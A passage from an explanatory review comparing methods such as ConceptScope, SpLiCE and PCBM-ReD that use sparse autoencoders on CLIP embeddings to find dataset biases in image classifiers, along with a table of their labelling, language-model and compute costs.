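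The method also found associations that nobody had annotated. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater. Mannequins often appear with necklaces, and bridegrooms with East Asian cultural settings. In SUN397, a collection of scenes, ice rinks are associated with New York City. SpLiCE made a similar discovery about the photographs of women in CIFAR100, so a large general vocabulary can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for.

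To see whether such associations affect classifiers, the researchers divided each class's test images into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and ran 34 ImageNet models on them. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak. The drop between the first two groups suggests that the models benefit from familiar surroundings. But images without those surroundings may also be unusual in other ways, which could explain some of the drop.

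*ConceptScope* criticises SpLiCE for requiring people to specify what counts as a bias, and says that its own method decides automatically. The method is only partly automatic, because the class labels determine what is relevant and the researchers chose the thresholds. A context concept counts as a bias if its average strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. Because this threshold is relative, it will usually flag something even in a well-balanced class. A flagged association, such as the one between sea turtles and beaches, isn't necessarily a fault, since sea turtles do come ashore to nest. A person still has to decide whether a classifier that depends on the beach would be a problem.

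### What each approach costs

All these classifiers need images labelled by class. Their other costs differ, as the table shows.

| Approach | Human labels for concepts | Language-model queries | Training before the final classifier | Decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with labelled concepts | About 1.3 million for the bird photographs | None | A concept predictor for each task | Which concepts to label |
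| Label-free CBM | None | Prompts for every class in each new task | A concept layer for each task | Which prompts and filters to use |
| SpLiCE | None | None | None | Which concepts to remove |
| DN-CBM | None | None | One SAE for all tasks | Which features are relevant |
| PCBM-ReD | None | Descriptions, summaries and scores for the features of each SAE | One SAE for each dataset | Which prompts to use and what counts as a shortcut |
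| ConceptScope | None | One description per retained feature | One SAE, reusable on similar images | Which thresholds to use and which associations matter |

Training an SAE on CLIP embeddings takes little compute by the standards of modern AI. At the speed that *ConceptScope* reports, its five passes through ImageNet would take about 22 hours on a single GPU, not counting the time to compute the embeddings. Finding good settings takes more. Rao and colleagues tried five learning rates, five sparsity penalties and three widths, which makes 75 combinations if they tested them all. They trained each SAE for 200 passes through the data. But they need to do this search only once for each version of CLIP.

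Language models are also affordable. In *ConceptScope*, describing 3,103 features with GPT-4o cost about $7. PCBM-ReD makes many more queries, because it needs descriptions of individual images as well as summaries and scores. With ViT-L/14, its SAE has 3,072 features, so ten candidates for each would give the language model more than 30,000 concepts to score. The process also has to be repeated for every new dataset.

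The time people spend inspecting features is harder to estimate, and none of these papers measures it. *ConceptScope* reduced the work by discarding about 90% of its features, including any that never activated strongly or that activated on too many images. This could remove features that represent biases. For example, a bias that affects most of a dataset might activate its feature on too many images. After this filtering, the method found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. At that rate, someone checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have about 2,450 associations to judge.
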